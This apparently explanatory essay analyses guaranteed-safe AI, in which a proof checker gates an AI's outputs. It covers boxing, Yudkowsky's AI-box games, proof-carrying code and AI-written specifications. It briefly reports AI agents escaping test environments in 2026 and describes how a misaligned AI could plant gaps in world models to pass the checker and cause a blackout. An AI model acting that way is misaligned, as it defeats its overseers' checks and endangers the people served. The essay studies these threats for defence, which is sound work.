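The basic design for guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a proof in T about what T proves. When the separate checker examines the certificate for a DNA order, the certificate proves in T only that filling that order is safe. If the developers replace the AI with a much cleverer one, they keep the same checker and need no theorem about the new AI.

Someone still has to believe that what the theory T proves is true. In a guaranteed-safe system, the people who chose T do this. Löb's theorem does not limit them, because their belief need not be a theorem of T. They can base it on a century of experience with similar axioms, or on a stronger theory. The AI MIRI envisioned would have had no one outside itself to make this judgment once it had surpassed its makers.

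A participant in an online discussion of Demski's research plan proposed a similar shortcut for the older problem. Researchers could assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, and let the rest become very powerful. Demski was doubtful because, if nobody understands what the algorithm has learned, it may contain something like an agent with its own views about self-improvement, and researchers would have to rule that out. Guaranteed-safe AI puts the unchanging part, a checker, outside the AI, where it can block an output regardless of what produced it. Demski's worry then matters less, as long as every output passes through the checker.

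An unchanging part is useful only if it restricts something. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader suggested an AI that could change its beliefs but not its methods of thinking and deciding. Others pointed to the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with permanent rules that can imitate any other computer, because its behaviour depends entirely on the program it is given. A proof checker also has permanent rules, but it rejects programs and actions that lack a valid certificate.

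### When the output is another AI

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI behind such a checker to write a new screener, B, for 5,000 other laboratories. The world model has to cover B's effects too, so the verifier has to account for what B will do before approving it. None of Dalrymple and colleagues' eight worked examples involves an AI designing another AI, but their definition allows four ways to handle that case.

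The developers could send every output of B through the original verifier. Direct checking is then enough, however clever B is, but it limits B's speed and independence. If B proposes 100 actions a second and the verifier needs a minute for each, keeping up takes 6,000 verifiers running in parallel. B also has to stop whenever it loses its connection to them.

Alternatively, the verifier could examine B and prove that it is safe on every input. Löb's theorem does not prevent this if the proof is about B's own calculations. For example, a verifier can prove that a synthesiser makes only sequences on a biosafety board's list, because comparing an order with a list doesn't involve judging what T proves. But B must be simple enough to analyse, and the most useful successors usually would not be.

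B could instead contain any AI at all, plus a copy of the proof checker, but this brings back the Löbian obstacle in full. The original verifier can prove from the code that B fills an order only if T proves the order safe. To approve B, it must then prove in T that whatever T proves safe is safe. One remedy is for the verifier that approves new screeners to use a stronger theory than the screeners do. Human approval also suffices, and it takes little effort here. People who already trust the checker in one laboratory can install it in another without reconsidering the logic, though they should ask whether the world model describes the second laboratory correctly. Relying on human approval becomes a serious limitation only if B must be free to issue its own screeners without asking anybody.

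The most cautious course is to forbid the AI to build other AIs. This removes the theoretical problem, but the rule is hard to write. For example, if an AI translates a program that trains neural networks into another programming language, the new program will train them too. The rule would have to forbid such programs, along with written instructions that a person could follow to build an AI. A rule this strict would not limit a DNA screener, which only accepts or refuses, but it would make a programming assistant much less useful and an AI researcher nearly useless.

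### When the system keeps learning

An AI can become its own successor without anyone installing a new one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post said that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another replied that a calculator's memory changes when someone enters a number, but its rules for arithmetic stay the same. This distinction between changing memory and changing rules can help verifiers.

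The household robot that Dalrymple and colleagues describe learns continuously. Since a policy may depend on the whole history of observations, a learning robot is still a single policy, and a verifier could in principle approve it once. In practice, that approval would have to cover every way the learning might go. If experience can change just 100 on–off settings, there are about 10³⁰ possible robots, and checking a billion of them each second would take about 40 trillion years. The verifier therefore needs one argument that covers them all, which is Vingean reflection again. Löb's theorem is relevant only if the robot relies on proofs of its own.

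Direct checking works for some properties no matter how the robot learns. If a separate device limits the arm's force, the limit holds whatever the robot believes. Direct checking does not work for harm that depends on context, such as handing someone the wrong medicine, unless the checker also knows the context.

Alternatively, the developers could freeze the robot's rules and let only its memory change. When the occupant hurts a shoulder, the robot records the injury and follows an existing rule for lifting people with injured shoulders. The verifier can cover every entry the memory allows. But the robot cannot invent a new way to lift somebody whose condition the designers never considered. It has to wait for them to approve an update, and waiting is risky for a person who needs help now.

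Human approval of each update is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. People can read a new rule about shoulders, but they can't tell from a change to a billion numbers in a neural network what the robot will do differently, so they would be relying on test results.

### When somebody replaces the checker

Engineers will want faster software, mathematicians may want more powerful axioms, and regulators will change the specification. Each of these changes would produce a new checker that needs approval. The kind of change determines whether the old checker can approve the new one.

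| Change | Can a proof in the old system justify it? | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software for the same logic | Yes: a proof that the new program accepts only certificates the old one would accept | Whether the proof describes the program and hardware correctly |
| A stronger logic that includes the old one | No: a proof of the new logic's consistency would also prove the old one consistent | Whether the new axioms are true |
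| A stricter specification | Yes: a proof that whatever meets the new specification also meets the old | Whether the extra restrictions are worth their cost |
| A looser specification | No | Whether the newly permitted effects are acceptable |

The software case works because the proof is about which certificates a program accepts, and does not require everything T proves to be true. People only have to decide in advance that an equivalent checker is an acceptable replacement.

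The second row follows from Löb's theorem. Let φ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that □φ implies φ, because a consistent theory never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ and so be inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore never proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a proof would give little assurance anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

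If a safety checker used an inconsistent logic, someone could produce a valid certificate for any action, including an unsafe one. Per Martin-Löf proposed an inconsistent theory of types in 1971, and Jean-Yves Girard found the contradiction within about a year. Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic or standard set theory after a century of use.

People who build proof checkers work within this limit by relying on well-tested axioms and proving what they can. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to prove its own logic consistent after adding a stronger axiom. Without that axiom, he proved the consistency of a weaker version of the logic that lacked the axiom of infinity. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for the proof system Coq inside Coq, but they had to assume a property of its logic that implies consistency. They also noted that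 people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's existing checker. For now, a false certificate is much more likely to come from a software bug than from a contradiction in mathematics. Keeping the checker very small reduces the risk of such bugs, and requiring several independently written checkers to agree makes it less likely that a bug in one will lead to a false certificate.

A rule against changing the logic would therefore restrict engineers very little. The proof of the seL4 microkernel uses a logic weaker than ordinary set theory, and engineers seldom need anything stronger. Freezing the specification is far more restrictive, because scientific knowledge and public opinion change. People can let the checker approve stricter specifications automatically and review looser ones themselves. They must then approve every new permission, which limits how fast a system can take on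 new kinds of work.

### When there is no end date

A safety proof can cover a system that runs forever. For example, if engineers prove that an unchanging cooling controller always leaves a safe tank safe a minute later, they have proved that, under the model, a tank that starts safe stays safe forever. The proof is harder if the controller can keep replacing itself, because engineers would then have to show that each version approves only safe successors. This is the induction that MIRI wanted.

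If a system runs for a fixed term, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, nobody has to prove anything about an endless series of successors. A system that people re-approve every month needs twelve proofs a year, each about one version. A fixed term makes even the countdown of theories usable. A spacecraft that must replace its own controller every month for five years, out of contact with Earth, could start with T₆₀. It would have to stop making replacements when it reached T₀, but by then its mission would be over.

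Fixed terms suit systems that can stop safely or hand over to a backup. They limit only how long the AI makes decisions, not how long those decisions have effects. If an AI releases another AI on the last day of its term, switching off the first does not stop the second. Either the term therefore needs a rule about successors, or the world model has to keep modeling the released AI after the term ends.

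### Avoided or postponed?

Guaranteed-safe AI avoids the problem of trusting a successor, without solving it, as long as a checker outside the AI examines every output and people decide whether to adopt new logics or looser specifications. Those conditions are easy to meet for a DNA synthesiser or a power grid, and much easier to meet than any in the tiling research, where the best theorem still allows only one response to change at a time.

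Demski prefers the harder route of proving safety properties of a whole system and showing that they persist, rather than proving a safety condition for every action. His reason is somewhat persuasive when harm comes from many actions that are each acceptable alone. But he expects tiling theory to need much more work before it can give developers non-obvious advice, and in 2024 he knew of no one else from the earlier research who was still working on it.

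Guaranteed-safe AI only postpones the problem of trusting successors if developers want AI to design them faster than people can review them. Developers could keep the outside checker and accept its delays, or restrict the AI to successors simple enough to verify. To avoid both limits, they need a proof that the system stays safe through each redesign by an AI that nobody can predict, and no one has found one for a realistic system.

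## Is a verified gatekeeper just a better box?

A gatekeeper outside the AI resembles a much older safety idea called boxing, which limits the danger from an AI by restricting the channels through which it can act on the world. For example, the AI might run on a computer with a single text screen and no network connection. Advocates of Friendly AI rejected boxing as their main plan long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI, and some of their reasons also apply to a gatekeeper.

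### Why the older programme rejected boxes

One reason was that the person at the screen might be talked into releasing the AI. "Humans are not secure," Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 on a web page about his AI-box experiment. People kept telling him that they could always say no, whatever an AI typed. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, while the other person played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper didn't let him out.

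He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. He reports that he kept to certain limits in both games. He could not offer the gatekeeper real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that released him did not count. The players kept their conversations secret.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the confident claim that nobody could be persuaded to let the AI out, since an ordinary human managed it twice, but they are poor evidence of how often a real guard would do so. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. His rules also gave all the authority to one person, who had to keep talking. A laboratory could require several people to agree, a variant he suggested for future tests.

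The other reason was that a perfectly sealed AI, though harmless, is useless to its owners, so they have to let something out. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle that produces only text still affects the world if engineers build a machine it has described.

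### One output through the gate

Dalrymple and colleagues devote one paragraph to whether their scheme shares the problems of boxing, and answer only by distinguishing it from earlier proposals. Those proposals, they write, tended to limit the type of channel, whereas theirs formally verifies what the AI sends through it. A 100-word limit lets through any 100 words, while a verified gate could let through a thousand pages if a proof showed that the effects were acceptable.

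An invented example shows how the gate works. An AI controls how much water leaves a steep-sided reservoir with a surface of 3.6 square kilometres. The specification requires the water level to stay below the top of the dam, at 50 metres, and the release never to exceed 300 cubic metres a second, because more would flood a town downstream. In the world model, rivers and rain bring in between 0 and 300 cubic metres a second. The level is now 49.5 metres.

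1. **Proposal.** The AI proposes to release 100 cubic metres a second for the next two hours and save the rest of the water for generating electricity later.
2. **Certificate.** It attaches a proof. At worst, 200 cubic metres more come in than go out each second, which adds 1.44 million cubic metres in two hours. That raises the level by 0.4 metres, to 49.9.
3. **Check.** A small program reads the current level from a sensor, takes the world model and specification from its own files, and confirms every line of the proof. It also confirms that the proof is about the release the AI actually proposed.
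4. **Release or refusal.** If every line holds, the program sends exactly that instruction to the sluice gates. Had the AI proposed to release nothing, the level could have reached 50.1 metres. No valid proof would have existed, and the program would have refused.
5. **Fallback.** After a refusal, or if no proof arrives in time, a simple controller releases 300 cubic metres a second. No more than that can flow in, so the level cannot rise. This wastes water but meets the specification.

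Any whole number of cubic metres from 51 to 300 would pass, so the AI has 250 plans to choose from. The proof shows that the chosen plan is acceptable, but the AI could still have chosen it for a bad reason.

If engineers instead verify the AI's whole policy in advance, no gate needs to operate while the system runs, and the comparison with a box is weaker.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

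Computer scientists built gates of this kind for ordinary software in the 1990s. An application may run faster if the operating system lets it put some of its code in the kernel, but a fault there can corrupt everything else. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described a kernel that publishes a safety policy and accepts a program from anyone if the program comes with a proof that it obeys the policy.

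Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), works through a short function that adds up the whole numbers in a list. The policy of the host computer specifies which memory the function may read and what kind of data it must return. The method has three stages:

- The author of the function works out a logical formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The author then has to prove it, which is the hard part. The proof relies on a fact that stays true each time the program goes round its loop: one part of the processor's memory holds a valid list and another holds a whole number.
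- The host works out the same formula from the code it has received and checks that the proof establishes it.
- The host runs the function as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and any altered program that still passes also satisfies the policy. The host therefore doesn't need to identify the program's author. A digital signature would show who had vouched for the program, but trustworthy people make mistakes. The proof's guarantee depends only on the checker being correct and the host's policy being sound.

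The policy requires the function to return a whole number, but the proof doesn't have to show that the number is the correct sum. A function that always returned 7 would pass, and so would one that never finished. Neither would corrupt the host's memory, which is all this policy was meant to protect.

Guaranteed-safe AI keeps this division of labour, but a gatekeeper's world model may have to describe rivers or human bodies. Necula's proofs needed a model of only a processor, which people had designed to follow written rules.

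### A theorem prover in a box

In an early online discussion of AI failsafes, one participant proposed combining a box with a proof checker. Developers would build an AI that takes mathematical statements in a simple formal notation and returns proofs, and they would keep it in a box where only a proof checker could see its output. They would then use it to prove that another AI's code was correct. No human would read the proofs, so the AI could not persuade anyone. The developers would still need a checker simple enough to be proved correct, which the participant thought difficult but possible. Another participant mentioned HOL Zero, a small proof checker whose makers paid $100 to anyone who found a flaw that undermined its proofs.

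*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post by the researcher Paul Christiano, goes much further. Christiano imagines boxing a hostile superintelligence until it has turned itself into an AI that a program can certify as friendly. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to certify a mind built by an enemy before they could build a friendly one directly. The proofs this commenter had in mind would start with a simple AI in trusted hands and follow it through a billion rewrites, so they would not work on a finished mind from a hostile source.

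This objection is strong against certifying minds but much weaker against certifying outputs. Necula's host can accept programs from an enemy because "reads only permitted memory" is a simple property of code. Nobody has found an equally simple property that makes a mind friendly. A gatekeeper's designers don't need one, because they ask only for a proof about a release of water.

Christiano returned to the problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), where he imagines a brilliant, hostile genie in a bottle. Every message it sends passes through a filter, which the owner can set to change the message in any way. The later post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a very strict filter, which releases only provably correct answers to formally specified questions. The question already determines the answer, so the AI can only supply it or fail to. In one version, the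 checker reports only whether it received a valid proof, then discards the proof.

Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, reaches almost the same design through a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and she restricts it further each time Bob objects. She ends with a machine that proves theorems chosen in advance, a verifier that outputs 0 or 1, and thermite to destroy the verifier afterwards. Bob agrees this might work but says it is now useless, because MIRI's researchers hardly ever knew exactly which theorem they wanted to prove, and most of their work was finding the right statement. He guesses the machine would have put their field ahead by a week or a month. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems too. Bob replies that this would again give it a rich channel and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

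The reservoir gatekeeper is a compromise between Alice's two machines. People fix the form of the theorem, "this release keeps the level below 50 metres", and the AI fills in the release. The gatekeeper is useful because the AI makes that choice, but the AI could also misuse that freedom. With 250 acceptable plans, its choice carries about eight bits of information, compared with one bit from Alice's verifier. If the output were a long computer program, vastly more versions would be acceptable, and the proof would constrain only the properties that people had thought to specify.

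Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something close to the early forum proposal as a way to automate the expert labour of verification. Their agent would interact only with a theorem prover and could only add to a library of formal facts. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science, and would never learn to communicate with people about anything else. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the outside world, which would limit its potential to seek power. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) had already surveyed research connecting theorem provers with question-answering AI.

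Restricting the AI to a narrow channel is a better safeguard than keeping it ignorant. An AI cannot persuade a proof checker, so the checker works just as well if the AI knows a great deal about people. Ignorance is also harder to guarantee, because the computer science literature covers networks, computer security and AI itself.

### What remains of the case against boxes

A gatekeeper removes the objection that an AI could persuade its guard, because no argument can make an invalid proof valid. But the AI could still persuade people elsewhere in the system. If the reservoir AI is allowed to attach an explanation for the engineers, what they do after reading it is one of the AI's effects, so the world model has to cover that too. With a chatbot, people read everything that passes the gate. The gatekeeper therefore removes the objection fully only where the outputs go to machines, or where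 people see too little of them to be persuaded.

The complaint that boxing makes an AI less useful is also much weaker against a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper lets an AI affect the world within proven limits, so the AI's owners don't have to choose between sealing it in and trusting it. The gatekeeper's usefulness depends on how many good plans anyone can prove safe.

Gaps remain in the world model and the specification. The reservoir model includes rivers and rain, but not a landslide that pushes a wave over the dam. The specification limits the flow but not how fast it changes, so the AI could raise the release from 51 to 300 cubic metres a second within moments and sweep away people wading downstream.

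Faults in the surrounding equipment can also make a system unsafe despite a valid proof. The proof about a visiting program depends on the host computer behaving as specified, and *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* covers methods for reasoning about whether it does. If the reservoir's sensor reads 0.2 metres too low, the true level is 49.7 metres, and the approved plan could raise it to 50.1. Tamper-resistant hardware with proofs of its own could make such faults less likely.

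The checker must also be the only route to the sluice gates. If the AI can send the gates instructions some other way, the proof is irrelevant. A verified gatekeeper therefore needs a box around the AI, with the checker as the only way out. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach is neutral about which boxing methods developers use, but a system that relies on a gatekeeper has to use some.

The box matters most before deployment, because developers must run an AI to train and test it, often before they have a specification for its eventual job. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents escaped their test environments, which is good evidence that limits on channels can fail. A gatekeeper on the finished product would not have prevented those escapes. Developers could also put a gatekeeper around the training environment, but they would need a specification for everything an agent might try during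 training.

People may also bypass a gate that works. When the reservoir gatekeeper refuses the plan to release nothing, the fallback lets out 2.16 million cubic metres of water in two hours. An operator who has seen fifty refusals and no floods will be tempted to install an override. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that people have a reason to skip costly safety measures. They argue that much of the cost of verification comes at the start, because developers can reuse specifications and methods for each new AI, whereas they have to pay for a full set of tests every time. Reuse makes gatekeepers cheaper to build, but it doesn't reduce what operators lose when a gatekeeper refuses a plan.

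Necula's method had a commercial advantage. He and Lee used it for packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Their filters ran faster than comparable ones because the proof made checks during operation unnecessary, so even a user who didn't care about safety had a reason to want the proof. A gatekeeper usually makes an AI slower and more restricted, so its owner may have little reason to keep it unless a regulator, insurer or customer insists on the certificate.

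## Can advanced AI be trusted to write its own world models and proofs?

A gatekeeper only checks proof certificates. Someone has to write the world model and the specification, and then the certificates, and people cannot do this at the scale the programme needs. The seL4 proof showed how slow this work is by hand, and AI now produces new code faster than anyone can verify it. Ammann cites a model that, on its own, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

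World models are a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write them by hand when they know or control a system's surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, they expect a machine will have to write them. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes chance events. People may be able to read the program because language models learn from code that people wrote, but making it predict accurately would be hard.

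Guaranteed-safe AI therefore relies on AI to write the world models and proofs meant to keep it safe. The risk depends on which parts people can check without trusting the AI that wrote them.

### Training a prover on its own successes

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language that a proof checker can read. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a loop, based on work by their co-author Christian Szegedy, that uses it to train an expert prover:

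1. An AI indexes the literature of mathematics and computer science so that it can look up relevant results.
2. A language model, the translator, extracts definitions and statements and puts them into formal language. It learns from a small stock of translations that people have checked, and from translating statements there and back to see whether the meaning survives.
3. A second model, the prover, starts from existing formal theorems and tries to prove each new statement, sometimes using the published proof as a sketch.
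4. An ordinary proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt.
5. The prover trains on the accepted proofs. If a proved statement also helps to prove others, as the original did, the loop counts its translation as correct and the translator trains on it.

The loop then repeats with a better translator and a better prover. It can run without human teachers because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it is much harder to find the factors of 8,051 than to check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. The loop can therefore use a prover that is unreliable or even hostile, because checking will expose any invalid proof.

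Ammann wants to use the same asymmetry for physical systems. An engineer can show that a controller is stable by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls until the system settles. Finding one by hand is often hopeless for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn a candidate, and checking the candidate takes much less work than finding it.

Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about the proof language Lean, describes 13 million lines of code that Anthropic generated to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

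The last step of the loop is weak because proving a formal statement does not show that it is a faithful translation. If the translator turns "there are infinitely many primes" into "there is a prime", the prover will succeed at once. Requiring statements to be useful elsewhere should catch many such errors, since a weak statement helps to prove very little. The errors that remain do little harm to the prover, which can train on a mistranslated problem as well as on any other, but a mistranslated safety specification is much more serious.

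### The empty list

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The AI also writes the specification, which requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next.

The AI then supplies a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order, so the program meets the specification for every possible input. The proof is perfect and the program is useless. Tightening the specification takes several attempts:

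| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list |
| The output is in order and as long as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| The output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| The output is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input | None, though a program that takes a century would pass |

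AI-written specifications can omit important requirements. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list would satisfy it because it did not require the result to include every common element.

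An automated test found the gap by altering the correct output for a given input and counting how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct sorted output is [1, 2, 3], and four altered versions might be an empty list, [1, 2], [0, 2, 3] and [2, 1, 3]. The specification "the output is in order" rejects only the last, so it scores one in four, while the final specification in the table rejects all four. Somebody has to supply the correct outputs for the test. As Lahiri writes, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

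AI-written programs can pass verification at a high rate without being shown to give the right answers. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and the verification language Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of those accepted contained no statement of what the output should be. For these, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the method, whose example prompt did not include a request for a general statement about the output.

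Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of problems. If the tests and the software tools were sound, the specifications for those programs did not capture what the problems required.

### Errors that make proofs easier

Attempting a proof does expose some bad specifications. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Every attempt to prove it will therefore fail, and somebody will look for the reason.

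That mistake made the statement too strong, whereas the sorting specification was too weak, which made the proof easier, so nothing failed. World models can go wrong in the same two ways. If a model includes dangers that don't exist, good plans fail the check and their owners complain. If it leaves out a real danger, proofs of safety become easier to find. So if an AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, and its training rewards it only for finished proofs, it has an incentive to make the errors that put people at risk.

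Mathematicians can sometimes catch a wrongly stated theorem because it turns out to be impossible to prove, a safeguard that safety engineers mostly lack. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blog's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false. Proving a safety rule rarely gives the same reassurance, because a rule weakened by a mistake is usually still true and can still be proved.

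### From a list to a power grid

Suppose an AI writes the world model and specification for a controller that runs a national power grid. The specification requires that no line carry more current than its limit. A controller that disconnects every customer satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting rule. Engineers would notice this and add a requirement to meet at least 99 per cent of demand. The controller could still satisfy the specification while cutting off the same one per cent of homes all year.

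Errors in the world model are harder to notice. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused faults on transmission lines, and solar farms producing about 1,200 megawatts dropped out, largely because their equipment measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. An AI trained on earlier textbooks could have written a model in which solar farms stay connected through such a fault. Its proof that the grid survives the loss of any one line would have been valid for that model but would not have shown that the real grid was safe.

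That would be an honest mistake, but a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers didn't intend, could leave out the same effect on purpose. If a copy of it also ran the controller, the copy could propose plans that are provably safe in the model but would cause a blackout in reality. The checker would accept them, because its only information about solar farms comes from the model.

Auditing works much better against carelessness than against sabotage. Suppose the model has 5,000 equations and engineers have time to examine 100 chosen at random. If a careless author has made 200 mistakes, the engineers have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would warn them not to trust the rest. If a saboteur has altered one equation, the engineers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. They could improve that chance by concentrating on the equations that matter most for safety, provided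 they knew which those were.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that an AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI has no room to hide dangerous effects in it. This suits questions with one right answer, but a power grid can be modelled in many acceptable ways, and a malicious AI could hide dangerous effects in its choice among them.

### What AI can already prove

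AI's ability to find proofs has grown quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which *Nature* published in November 2025, learned by proving millions of problems that a machine had translated into Lean. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although people translated the competition problems for it. By May 2026, AI was settling open questions. The agent described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) resolved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

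On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

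According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Several separate proof checkers also accepted the proof. This is good evidence that people can rely on an AI's proof without understanding it, but the case is unusually favourable because mathematicians had written the specification long before.

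Other results from 2026 need more care. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, only some of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. Lean code doesn't guarantee a paper's main claim either. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

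In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem probably holds, but the readable proof in the paper was not the one the machine had checked. An engineer who read only a plain-language summary of a grid model could likewise be misled about what had been checked.

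### Specifications lag behind

Results are more mixed for software, which is closer than pure mathematics to what a gatekeeper needs. DafnyBench supplies programs with their specifications and tests whether an AI can restore missing hints for the verifier. The best success rate in the original study was about 68 per cent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89 per cent for the strongest single model in a later evaluation, and Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7 per cent in *AxDafny*.

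VeriContest is harder. It consists of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, and an AI has to start from a description in English. *VeriContest* (2026) reported these best scores in May:

| What the AI had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A program, from the description | 97.51% |
| A formal specification, from the description | 57.16% |
| A proof that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
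| All three | 6.76% |

The score for proofs may already be out of date, since *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) appeared in October. A better verifier can help an AI with proofs, but not with working out what the user meant. Researchers also measure specification writing less often. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified code, only two of which require the AI to write the specification.

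These are also small, self-contained puzzles whose descriptions people wrote to be unambiguous. Lahiri points out that nobody is sure what a formal specification for a machine-learning pipeline should include. A power grid with customers, weather and markets would be at least as difficult to specify.

### Asking people what they meant

Ordinary requests are often ambiguous. Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want to keep one 2 (1, 2, 3, 4) or neither (1, 3, 4). Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that has an AI write several programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The developers could answer because each question was about a short list. A question such as "Should the grid let this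 town lose power for an hour to reduce the risk of a national blackout?" is just as clear, but answering it takes expertise and authority.

The older programme gave this work to the AI. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would in effect have written its own specification, using its own model of the world and of human minds. In the newer scheme, the AI writes a draft for people to approve. It still has to understand what people mean to write a good draft, but if it misunderstands, somebody may correct the error before the draft is used.

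One advantage of the older ideal was that an AI that shared people's aims would look for gaps in its own instructions and tell people about them. An AI that drafted world models and proofs without sharing those aims would do so only to the extent that its training had rewarded it for finding gaps.

### Would such an AI already be dangerous?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI suspect that it is circular because it would rely on the kind of system it is meant to protect people from. They argue that only AI can write detailed world models quickly enough, that writing them well takes a deep understanding of how the world works, and that an AI with this understanding could already use it to do great harm. Dickson's fear that AI's help with modelling will come too late is a version of this objection.

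Dalrymple and colleagues propose making an AI prover safer to trust by boxing it and giving it little knowledge of the world it might harm. They think systems below human level could automate much of the work at close to expert standard. Limiting the prover's knowledge is a good safeguard for proofs, which require no knowledge of power stations or viruses. The same safeguard isn't available for world models, because an AI has to know how pathogens spread to write a useful model of an epidemic.

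Ammann would use AI in modelling only to assist human experts, who would remain responsible for the model. This keeps a person involved at every step, but the work can go only as fast as those people can follow, even though the reason for using AI was to work faster.

The case for narrow systems has also weakened since then. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand because he expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. Claude's part in the Riemann proof suggests that he was probably right. But general-purpose models know a great deal about the world, and some broke out of their test environments in 2026. The circularity objection is therefore half right. AI learned to write difficult proofs in time to help, before people lost control of it, but the models that could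 do this were already dangerous in some respects.

### Setting AIs against each other

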